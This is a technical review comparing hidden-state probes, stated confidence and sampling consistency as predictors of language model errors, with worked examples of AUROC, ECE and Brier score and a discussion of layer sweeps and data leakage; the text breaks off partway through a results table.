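# Hidden-State Probes, Stated Confidence and Sampling Consistency as Predictors of Language Model Errors

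## Three ways to predict a language model's mistakes

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. When people use one to answer questions, some of the answers are wrong, and the error rate depends on the questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, got 73% of one set of trivia questions right but under 7% of a harder set of factual questions. Wrong answers tend to read as fluently as right ones, so researchers look for a score that is high when an answer is probably correct and low when it probably isn't.

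Researchers have three main ways to score how likely a language model's answer is to be right. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, which are numbers it computes while answering. They can ask the model how sure it is. Or they can ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Most studies also include two related scores, token log-probability and P(True), which come from the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, or pieces of text.

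### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector using information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) write it as h with one index for the layer and another for the token.

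OPT-6.7b, which several early studies used or drew on, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. A 50-token answer therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers. Anyone who wants to predict errors from hidden states has to pick a layer and a token first.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A hidden state can reflect everything before its token but nothing after it. The hidden state at the end of a question may therefore carry information about whether the model can generally answer that question, but it is the same whether the model goes on to sample a right answer or a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues point out that telling those two cases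 apart requires a hidden state from the answer itself or from after it.

### Training a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects questions with known answers, has the model answer them, grades each response as correct or wrong, and records the hidden state at the chosen layer and token. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so that a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the answers graded correct and low for the others. The standard method minimises a sum in which each correct answer contributes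 −log p and each wrong answer contributes −log(1 − p), so a confident prediction that turns out wrong adds a large amount. For OPT-6.7b the probe would have 4,097 quantities to fit, enough to memorise a small training set, so researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights.

Xi and colleagues applied this method to two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using the hidden state at the last token before the final answer. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 700 of its grades by hand. They chose which layer to use by testing on a separate set of TriviaQA questions, because choosing the layer that did best on the test questions would make the probe look better than it is.

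To train a probe, Orgad and colleagues label the responses of the model under study to ordinary question sets, so a different model, with different mistakes, needs new labels. They exclude cases where the model refuses to answer. No other signal depends on labels this heavily, so one could object that the probe's ability to predict errors comes from the labels and wasn't already present in the model.

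The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They added an output to a language model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction correct as the training target. Their method was not quite a probe, because they retrained the whole model along with the new output.

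Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states without changing the model. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in facts from tables. For example, replacing the 1 in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with 34 makes the sentence false. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled sentences as examples, did little better than guessing.

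That experiment differs from later practice in two ways. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. The researchers also supplied most of the sentences, so the main test was whether hidden states separate true statements from false ones, which is related to predicting a model's own errors but isn't the same task. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false model output, still includes a version of the method as a baseline.

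### Asking the model

Stated confidence is much simpler to get. Researchers prompt the model for an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the term "verbalized probability" for such reports, which could be a number like 61% or a phrase like "medium confidence".

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then tried the approach on chat models with no special training for it, among them GPT-4 and Claude 2. They compared several ways of asking. In one, the model gave its guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in a single reply. In another, it answered first and gave the probability in a second reply. In a third, it gave up to four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers kept the one with the highest. They also let models choose from a list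 of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and turned each phrase into a number using a survey of 123 people. The stated numbers were typically a better match for the models' accuracy than how often the model gave the same answer across ten samples. This held less consistently for Claude 1 and Llama 2 than for the GPT models.

A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step, in which the final hidden state at the end of the prompt sets the probabilities of the possible confidence labels. Stated confidence therefore depends on hidden states, as a probe's prediction does. But researchers train the probe to predict whether an answer is correct, using a hidden state they choose.

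Models tend to state the same few high confidence values, which leaves many answers tied. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes stated confidences as falling mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Models also sometimes give no usable number. When Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100, they got a score for only 72% of its responses on one question set.

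Models also express confidence through their ordinary wording. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to rate how sure each answer sounded, based on words like "probably" and "might". This method still relies on what the first model writes, but the score also depends on how the second model interprets it.

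### Sampling several answers

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can answer the same question differently each time. If it answers "Glasgow" four times and "York" once, sampling consistency scores "Glasgow" at 4/5 and "York" at 1/5. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns "Glasgow".

Counting is easy when answers are single numbers or letters. In free text it isn't, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a small language model judge, for each pair, whether the first answer implies the second and the second implies the first. If both held, the two answers went into one group. On 300 hand-labelled cases per this kind of check the judge was right more than nine times in ten. Semantic entropy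 is then the entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the groups c

Here x is the question and p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. The entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Counting these as three separate answers gives an entropy of 0.94, and merging the first two lowers it to 0.33.

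Where token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace p(c | x). The Glasgow example then has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms, as above). Agreement and entropy are closely related, but entropy also depends on how the remaining samples are grouped. If an answer turns up in two samples out of five, its agreement score is 2/5 whatever the other three are. The entropy is 0.67 if those three all agree with each other and 1.33 if they all differ. Agreement also gives each answer its own score, which matters when choosing among answers, while semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question.

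Neither method needs labels, but the sampling randomness has to be set sensibly. A model that always picks its most probable token would give the same answer every time, so its consistency couldn't help predict mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues found that a moderate setting worked best in their experiments, since too much randomness made the answers worse.

### Token log-probability and P(True)

The model already gives a probability to each token it writes, so the score that takes the least computation is a summary of those probabilities. Tao and colleagues average their logarithms over the n tokens of a response, (1/n) Σ log p(token i | all the text before it), and then exponentiate the result. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the response has probability 0.36 and the averaged score is 0.71. Without the averaging, long answers would tend to score lower just because they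 are long. Orgad and colleagues tested another option, which is to take the lowest token score in the response, since a single uncertain word may determine whether the answer is right.

These probabilities apply to specific wordings of a fact. When two phrasings of the same fact are about equally likely, the model gives each a middling probability, however reliably it states the fact. Azaria and Mitchell similarly object that a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on whether it is true.

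P(True) partly avoids this problem by asking the model a second question. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability it gave to (A). Different phrasings of the same fact therefore lead to the same short reply. The method did poorly without worked examples in the prompt, typically giving probabilities close to 50%, and adding examples made the probabilities more accurate. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, which makes that version partly a consistency method.

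The signals ask for quite different things from whoever wants to use them:

| Signal | Labelled answers | Access to the model | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Needed for training | Hidden states | None |
| Stated confidence | Not needed | Text only | A few tokens, or a second reply |
| Agreement among k answers | Not needed | Text only | k − 1 more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Not needed | Text, plus token probabilities in the original form | Several answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
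| P(True) | Not needed, though examples help | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Token log-probability | Not needed | Token probabilities | None |

Labels do come back in for all six once somebody wants to know how well a signal works.

### Does the score rank right answers above wrong ones?

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines it as the area under the curve produced by moving a cut-off through the score's whole range and plotting the share of correct answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. An equivalent definition that is easier to work with is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score gets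 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value under 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Orgad and colleagues, for example, measured 0.45 for P(True) with one model on a test of pronoun resolution. Semantic entropy is high when the model is unsure, so its sign has to be reversed before computing AUROC.

Here is an invented example small enough to do by hand. A model answers six different questions, four of them correctly.

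| Answer | Outcome | Probe | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.9 | 95 | 5/5 |
| B | Correct | 0.8 | 95 | 5/5 |
| C | Correct | 0.7 | 95 | 4/5 |
| D | Correct | 0.4 | 90 | 2/5 |
| E | Wrong | 0.6 | 95 | 5/5 |
| F | Wrong | 0.2 | 90 | 2/5 |

Pairing each of the four correct answers (A to D) with each of the two wrong ones (E and F) gives eight pairs. The probe scores A, B and C above E but D below it, and it scores all four above F. The correct answer has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

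Ties account for most of the points that stated confidence loses. A, B and C each tie with E, which gives 1.5 points, and D loses to E. Against F, three win and one ties, which gives 3.5. The total is 5 out of 8, or 0.625. Two of those five points are half-credits from ties, so finer-grained confidence numbers could have raised or lowered the result.

Agreement does worst. E is a wrong answer that the model repeated in all five samples, so A and B only tie with it, and C and D lose: 1 point. F gives 3.5 again. The AUROC is 4.5/8 = 0.5625, barely better than a coin. (The scores are made up, so the order of the three signals means nothing here.)

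AUROC usually pools answers to many questions, so a high value doesn't show that a score can separate correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the score doesn't help pick a correct response to either question, because every response to the same question has the same score.

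Within-question AUROC detects this problem by comparing correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question, again with half credit for ties, and averaging over the questions that have both kinds. In the two-question case it is 0.5. Semantic entropy always gets 0.5 on this measure because it gives every answer to a question the same score. Zhou and colleagues also found the gap in real data. Across five models and four scores based on token probabilities, every score was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Such scores can still help someone decide which answers to send to a human reviewer, but they are poorly suited to picking the best of ten answers to one question.

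### Does the number mean what it appears to mean?

AUROC only looks at order. Halve every score and it doesn't change. But a person who reads "90%" will expect nine answers in ten to be right, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far off that expectation is. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them. In each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

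ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the example, both stated values fall in the top bin. Average confidence there is 93.3% and accuracy is 66.7%, so the ECE is 0.267.

A well-known weakness of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score with no ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the model had reported 66.7% confidence every time, all six answers would fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both two-thirds, and the ECE would be zero. The AUROC would be 0.5, since all eight pairs would be ties. Tian and colleagues give a similar example for yes-or-no questions, in which a system guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence.

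ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, each of the probe's six answers in the example has its own bin, and the probe's ECE is 0.333, worse than that of stated confidence. With two bins, split at 0.5, its ECE drops to 0.067. Six answers are far too few for ten bins, but the choice still matters in real studies, which have hundreds or thousands of answers, because papers choose bins differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of their ten bins. Tao and colleagues also use ten bins but separately report a version with adaptive bins. Tian and colleagues describe a squared gap. These differences make it hard to compare ECEs across papers.

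The Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and lower scores are better.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE, ten bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.875 | 0.333 | 0.150 |
| Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.267 | 0.288 |
| Agreement | 0.5625 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
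| Always two-thirds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.222 |

In this example, ECE ranks the four in the reverse order of AUROC. The Brier score ranks the probe first and the constant second, ahead of stated confidence and agreement, because it heavily penalizes the high scores those two gave to the wrong answer E.

It is possible to see where the penalty comes from. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits the method to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and Murphy in 1973. Group the answers by the confidence p they received, and let q be the accuracy within a group. The average squared error in the group is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is a calibration error. The second is what remains even if the confidence is exactly right, and, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works out in full, averaging it over the groups gives a(1 − a) minus the average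 of (q − a)², where a is the overall accuracy. Putting the pieces together:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average of (q − a)². A higher value is better, and means that the signal sorts answers into groups that differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the model is right.

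In the example, the answers fall into two groups by stated confidence. The four answers at 95 have an accuracy of 0.75, and the two at 90 have an accuracy of 0.5. Reliability is therefore 0.080, resolution 0.014 and uncertainty 0.222, which gives a Brier score of 0.080 − 0.014 + 0.222 = 0.288. The reliability term is entirely due to overconfidence. Rescaling 95 to 75 and 90 to 50 would remove it and lower the Brier score to 0.208, a little better than the constant's 0.222. Rescaling can't add resolution, because it leaves the same answers in each group.

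Comparing Brier scores across question sets requires care because the uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy on each set. On the hard set where Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time, always reporting 6.6% confidence would score 0.062, which looks excellent but requires only knowing the average. Xi and colleagues report that the model's stated confidence scored 0.532 on that set.

Resolution isn't a substitute for AUROC either. In the example, agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, 0.028 against 0.014, but ranks the answers worse. This happens because answer C, the only one at 4/5, is correct, while one of the three answers at 5/5 is wrong. The difference in accuracy between those groups adds to resolution even though the group with the higher score is less accurate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* notes that, in the extreme case, a score that gives 0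 to every correct answer and 1 to every wrong one has the highest possible resolution.

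## Sweeps over layers and token positions

A probe usually takes one hidden state as its input, but a single answer can produce more than a thousand. To find the most informative ones, researchers run a sweep, in which they train a separate probe for every combination of layer and token position and compare the AUROCs. Answers differ in length, so the twelfth token of one has little in common with the twelfth token of another. Sweeps therefore mostly use positions that play the same role in every example, such as the last token of the question or the last token of the response.

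Each layer also offers more than one vector. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I²*, write a layer's work as a sum:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The attention step produces a(l), which carries information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, produces m(l). A probe can use any of the three. Orgad and colleagues used m after preliminary tests showed no significant difference. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.848 with h and 0.849 with m, so the choice between them seems to matter little for linear probes.

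### Choosing a layer and position without leakage

A sound sweep needs three sets of questions. Researchers fit the probes on the first, pick the best layer and position on the second (the validation set), and report the AUROC of that one choice on the third (the test set). Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples for each dataset that was large enough. They held back a fifth of the training examples for validation and picked a layer separately for each token position.

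The third set matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. If someone scores 1,000 useless probes on the same 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the scatter is independent, the best AUROC will be about 0.63, or about 0.56 with 500 answers of each kind. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a real sweep amounts to fewer independent tries, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

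The same thing happens more slowly when a team repeatedly reuses one test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, warns that test data become development data as soon as a result on them affects a later choice. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses one model's hidden states to check text from other models, is unusually open about having done this. Its headline AUROC of 0.879 is the best of eight pairings, on a test split already used to score about 944 configurations. The researchers did choose the layer properly, by cross-validation on the training data. The test split has 2,700 responses, so the AUROC is probably inflated by no more than about 0.02.

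To check how much their choice of probe configuration mattered, Xi and colleagues compared 1,760 configurations for Qwen3-14B and 1,496 for Ministral-3-8B, using only TriviaQA validation data. For each model, they then took the 40 configurations whose validation Brier scores were within 0.005 of the best and found the worst test result among them. On three question sets that the probe hadn't trained on, the worst ECEs for Qwen were 0.079, 0.164 and 0.132, compared with 0.529, 0.436 and 0.661 for stated confidence. An unlucky pick from the 40 would have raised the probe's ECE, but by far too little to erase its advantage over stated confidence.

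Sampling several answers to each question creates a separate problem. If researchers sample ten per question and put a random quarter of all answers in the test set, about 94% of the questions will have answers in both the training and test sets. A probe can then learn to identify a question and base its prediction on how often the model answered it correctly. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, avoid this by keeping all answers to a question in the same set, and note that the released code of at least one earlier detector doesn't.

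The inflation from ungrouped splits varies a lot between studies. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, it reached 0.03 AUROC compared with splits that kept each document's questions together. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared grouped and ungrouped splits across five models and found differences of at most 0.003, but detection was close to perfect with both, so scores had little room to rise.

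Leakage can also push a score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired examples that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.244, because what it had memorised about the first example was wrong for the second. Keeping pairs together raised this to 0.56. The best layer's accuracy was about 0.88, so a leaky split can distort both the choice of layer and the estimate of its accuracy.

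### The peak at the answer

Later work usually starts from the 2024 sweep by Orgad and colleagues. They tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without instruction tuning, on ten datasets covering trivia, arithmetic, pronoun resolution, sentiment and other tasks. The models wrote free text, always taking the most probable token, so each question had only one answer and sibling answers couldn't end up in both sets.

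For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's AUROC is high just after the question, falls as the model writes, and peaks at the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", those are the tokens of "Hartford". AUROC rises again near the end of the response but stays below the peak. It is mostly highest in the middle to later layers. The pattern is similar for nearly all the models and datasets.

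| Position of the probe | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

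(Both models in the table are the instruction-tuned versions, and the trivia set is TriviaQA.)

Finding the answer tokens helps much more for some models and tasks than for others. On trivia, the gain over the last token is 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama, so someone working only with Llama and trivia would lose little by skipping the search. On maths, the gain for Llama is 0.13. Answer tokens can also do worse than another position: for the untuned Mistral-7B, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the end of the question gave 0.88 and the last exact answer token 0.84.

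Oddly, the probe for Mistral on trivia also does better at the end of the question than at the last token, even though the last token comes after the answer. Later hidden states can draw on everything before them, but a linear probe may no longer be able to extract that information.

Other signals also predict errors better at the right token position. On trivia with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the lowest token score has an AUROC of 0.63 when taken over the whole response and 0.75 when taken over only the exact answer tokens. If a probe at the answer is compared with token scores from the full response, part of the probe's apparent advantage therefore comes from the position.

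### Finding the answer in free text

To find the exact answer tokens, Orgad and colleagues used simple rules for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they searched the response for the known correct answer, and if it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, with worked examples, to copy out the short answer. They made up to five attempts, checked that the result occurred in the response, and dropped the question if no attempt succeeded. When they had each model extract answers from 1,000 of its own trivia responses, the success rate was 95% to 99%.

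This procedure mostly locates correct answers by string matching and wrong ones by asking a language model. If the two methods tend to mark slightly different spans, the position itself may partly indicate the label. The procedure also can't run in deployment, where there is no known correct answer to search for. Orgad and colleagues say they chose it for efficiency and that a model could extract every answer instead.

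Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They used GPT-4o to extract the short answer whether or not it was correct, and their manual check found 96.6% of the extractions accurate. A probe at the last exact answer token still worked well, with an AUROC on trivia of 0.776 for Llama-3-8B and 0.817 for a version of Mistral-7B. The differences in extraction probably don't explain much of the original peak, but the two studies used different samples, so comparing them can't show exactly how much.

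Reasoning models offer a position that avoids the search. Xi and colleagues compared seven candidates:

- the first token after the chain of thought;
- the last token before the answer;
- the first answer token;
- the last answer token;
- the average over the answer tokens;
- the token before the stated confidence score;
- the score token itself.

The last token before the answer was the only position that was stable across models, datasets and sampling settings, and it was always close to the best. The prompt required a fixed marker before the answer, which made this position easy to find. This result is consistent with the earlier sweep, because a reasoning model has often already written its answer in the chain of thought before that token.

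In that study, the choice of layer did not have to be precise. AUROC was above chance from the early layers, and both ranking and calibration were best on a broad plateau. The study puts this plateau at roughly 60% to 65% of the model's depth, though it lists a somewhat wider range of layers, 21 to 27 out of 40 for Qwen and 20 to 24 out of 34 for Ministral. Results on unfamiliar question sets got worse towards the output layers, where the probes overfitted more easily.

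### Two routes to the same prediction

A sweep shows which position works best for a probe but not what information the probe uses there. Luo and colleagues studied this with 12 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-70B, and four sets of factual questions. They first identified the key tokens in each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?"

Their main intervention was attention knockout. For a probe at layer k, they set the attention weights from later tokens to the key question tokens to zero in layers 1 to k, so that later hidden states couldn't draw on those tokens directly. The probe's prediction changed sharply for some answers and hardly at all for others. They called an answer question-anchored if the predicted label flipped and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking attention to randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect.

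This contrast comes partly from the method, since the researchers sorted answers by whether the prediction flipped and then found larger changes among those that had. The sorting is also rough, because an answer scored near 0.5 can flip after a small change. Two other tests are more convincing because they apply different interventions to the same groups. In the first, the researchers replaced the subject of each correctly answered question with one from another question, and the probe's prediction flipped significantly more often for question-anchored answers. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. Predictions changed substantially for question-anchored answers and stayed about the same for the others.

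Question-anchored answers were also more often correct than those in the other group, and they tended to involve better-known people, places and things. This may mean that when the model has stored the fact, the hidden state at the answer reflects how well the answer fits the question, and that when it hasn't, the probe relies on features of the answer itself. Those features might include how obscure or generic the answer is, though the experiments don't identify them.

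A second probe predicted from the hidden states which group an answer belonged to, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 for the three models in the main results. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness, which is a much stronger claim than a classifier's AUROC can support. The predicted group is still useful in practice. Luo and colleagues used it to weight two correctness probes, one trained for each group. For Llama-3-8B on trivia, this raised AUROC from 0.776 to 0.812, compared with 0.787 for combining two ordinary probes. Adjusting the attention from answer tokens to question tokens, using trained weights, raised it to 0.831. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the weighted probes raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.746, compared with 0.712 for combining two ordinary probes, and the attention adjustment raised it to 0.791.

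### One token, many tokens or many layers

Instead of picking a position, researchers can average the hidden states over all the tokens, or train the probe to weight them. *ReLope* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses attention pooling:

pooled state = Σ w(t) h(t), where w(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(s))

The sum in the denominator runs over all token positions s. Training sets the vector q, and tokens whose hidden states point in a similar direction to q get more weight. Because q starts near zero, the weights are nearly equal at first and the result is close to a plain average. The researchers adopted this method after the last token was the strongest single fixed choice in their own sweep.

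*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling hidden states on the grounds that each one compresses and filters what came before, so a set of them can retain information that no single one does. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies pool different things. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) measured how spread out each attention head's weights were and combined these values over the answer tokens. The mean was best or tied for best, the maximum was within about 0.02 AUROC, and the minimum was worst. Because the mean covered only the answer, this result doesn't support averaging over a long response in which most tokens have little to do with correctness.

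Comparisons between token positions can mislead when a direction is fitted at only one of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction for detecting a concept at the last token, then applied it at every token and took the maximum, which lowered AUROC. The paper notes that this shows only that a direction fitted at one position doesn't transfer to others. It didn't test directions fitted on all positions.

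Sharma and colleagues summarize hidden states across both tokens and layers. For each number in the hidden state, they record its maximum and its 95th and 5th percentiles over the response, plus percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. The maximum captures a peak wherever it occurs, so they don't need to locate the answer tokens. They do this for a fixed window of nine middle layers and compress the result to 896 numbers without using labels before training a classifier. Earlier studies had pointed to middle layers, so they could fix the window in advance instead of tuning it on each dataset.

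Classifiers that use many layers often score higher than those that use one. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a basic probe had an AUROC of 0.756 in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 0.800 for a layer-wise network and 0.852 for a transformer working across layers. But these classifiers differ in design as well as in input, so the extra layers may not account for all of the improvement.

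InternalInspector lets us partly separate the two. Beigi and colleagues took the hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output from every layer of LLaMA-2-7B at one token. They fed these 32 × 4,096 × 3 numbers (about 393,000) to a convolutional network, a type of classifier designed for images. They trained it with the usual correctness objective and a contrastive one, which pulls the network's internal representations of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of wrong answers. They then measured how often the resulting score, with a threshold of 0.5, correctly classified an answer as right or wrong.

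| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, final hidden state | 0.596 | 0.606 | 0.575 |
| All layers, no contrastive objective | 0.627 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| All layers, with contrastive objective | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.763 |

The contrastive objective accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gain on the first two sets, and the extra layers and larger network account for the rest. Without that objective, the all-layer version does worse on CommonsenseQA than rescaled output probabilities, which reach 0.667.

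Depth still made some difference. With the full training method, layers 13 to 17 generally did better than layers 0 to 4 or 27 to 31, and all layers together did better than any of these groups. The type of vector mattered more here than in the linear sweeps. On TriviaQA, feed-forward outputs alone scored 0.703 and attention outputs 0.504. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, attention outputs scored higher, at 0.728 compared with 0.615 for feed-forward outputs.

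Beigi and colleagues describe taking the vectors at the last token of the input, which comes before any answer. Adding layers at that position therefore can't help pick the right answer among several to the same question.

### Readable and used

A high AUROC at some layer and position means that a classifier can recover correctness from the hidden states there, not that the model has assessed its answer. In a pilot, *Confidently Wrong* trained the same kind of linear probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625, because even random layers pass on surface features of the text. On that task, this score is a more sensible baseline than 0.5.

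Hidden states may encode correctness differently on two datasets even when probe performance peaks in the same place on both. Orgad and colleagues took the best layer and token for each dataset, trained probes there on the other datasets, and tested how well they transferred. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat the lowest score among the answer's tokens, which needs no training. Those that did were mainly transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question.

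It is hardest to establish whether the model uses the information when it answers. A researcher trains the probe's weights, and nothing in the model has to depend on the pattern they detect. Even the knockout experiments of Luo and colleagues measure changes in the probe's prediction, so they only show what the probe depends on.

Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires changing that state and checking what happens to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from a run in which the model reasoned step by step into a run in which it answered directly, and recorded whether each copy led to the right answer. On average, 17% of copies did for Llama-3.1-8B and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper then trained probes at each of several late layers to predict which states would lead to the right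 answer when copied, keeping all the states from one question in the same fold. The labels for these probes record a hidden state's effect on the answer, which an ordinary sweep does not measure.

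## Comparisons of the three signals on the same questions

A probe is only worth training if it predicts errors better than signals that are easier to get. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad comparison, covering eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. It tested how well each signal separated true statements from false ones, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China", and how well it predicted whether a model would answer a short factual question correctly. Probes were the most reliable overall, but stated confidence and sampling consistency were workable alternatives for instruction-tuned models.

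That result is now mostly of historical interest. In the question test, the probe and the stated confidence were both based on the question alone, before the model had answered, whereas later studies score answers the model has given. The researchers also measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a useless score gets a value equal to the share of correct answers. That share ranged from about 11% to 27% across models, so the values are hard to compare between them.

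### Stated confidence and a probe

Xi and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four factual sets and sampled ten answers per question, each with its own chain of thought. They prompted the model to think about both the question and its confidence before stating how confident it was. They then scored the same answers with the TriviaQA probe.

The probe performed best in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, four question sets and three measures (AUROC, ECE and Brier score). For Ministral-3-8B, the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.919, compared with 0.669 for stated confidence. Both did badly on SimpleQA, the hardest set, with AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.531 respectively.

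The results for Qwen3-14B cover three more question sets. Xi and colleagues trained a new probe for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and also tested it on the harder MMLU-Pro. For MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, they used the TriviaQA probe unchanged.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
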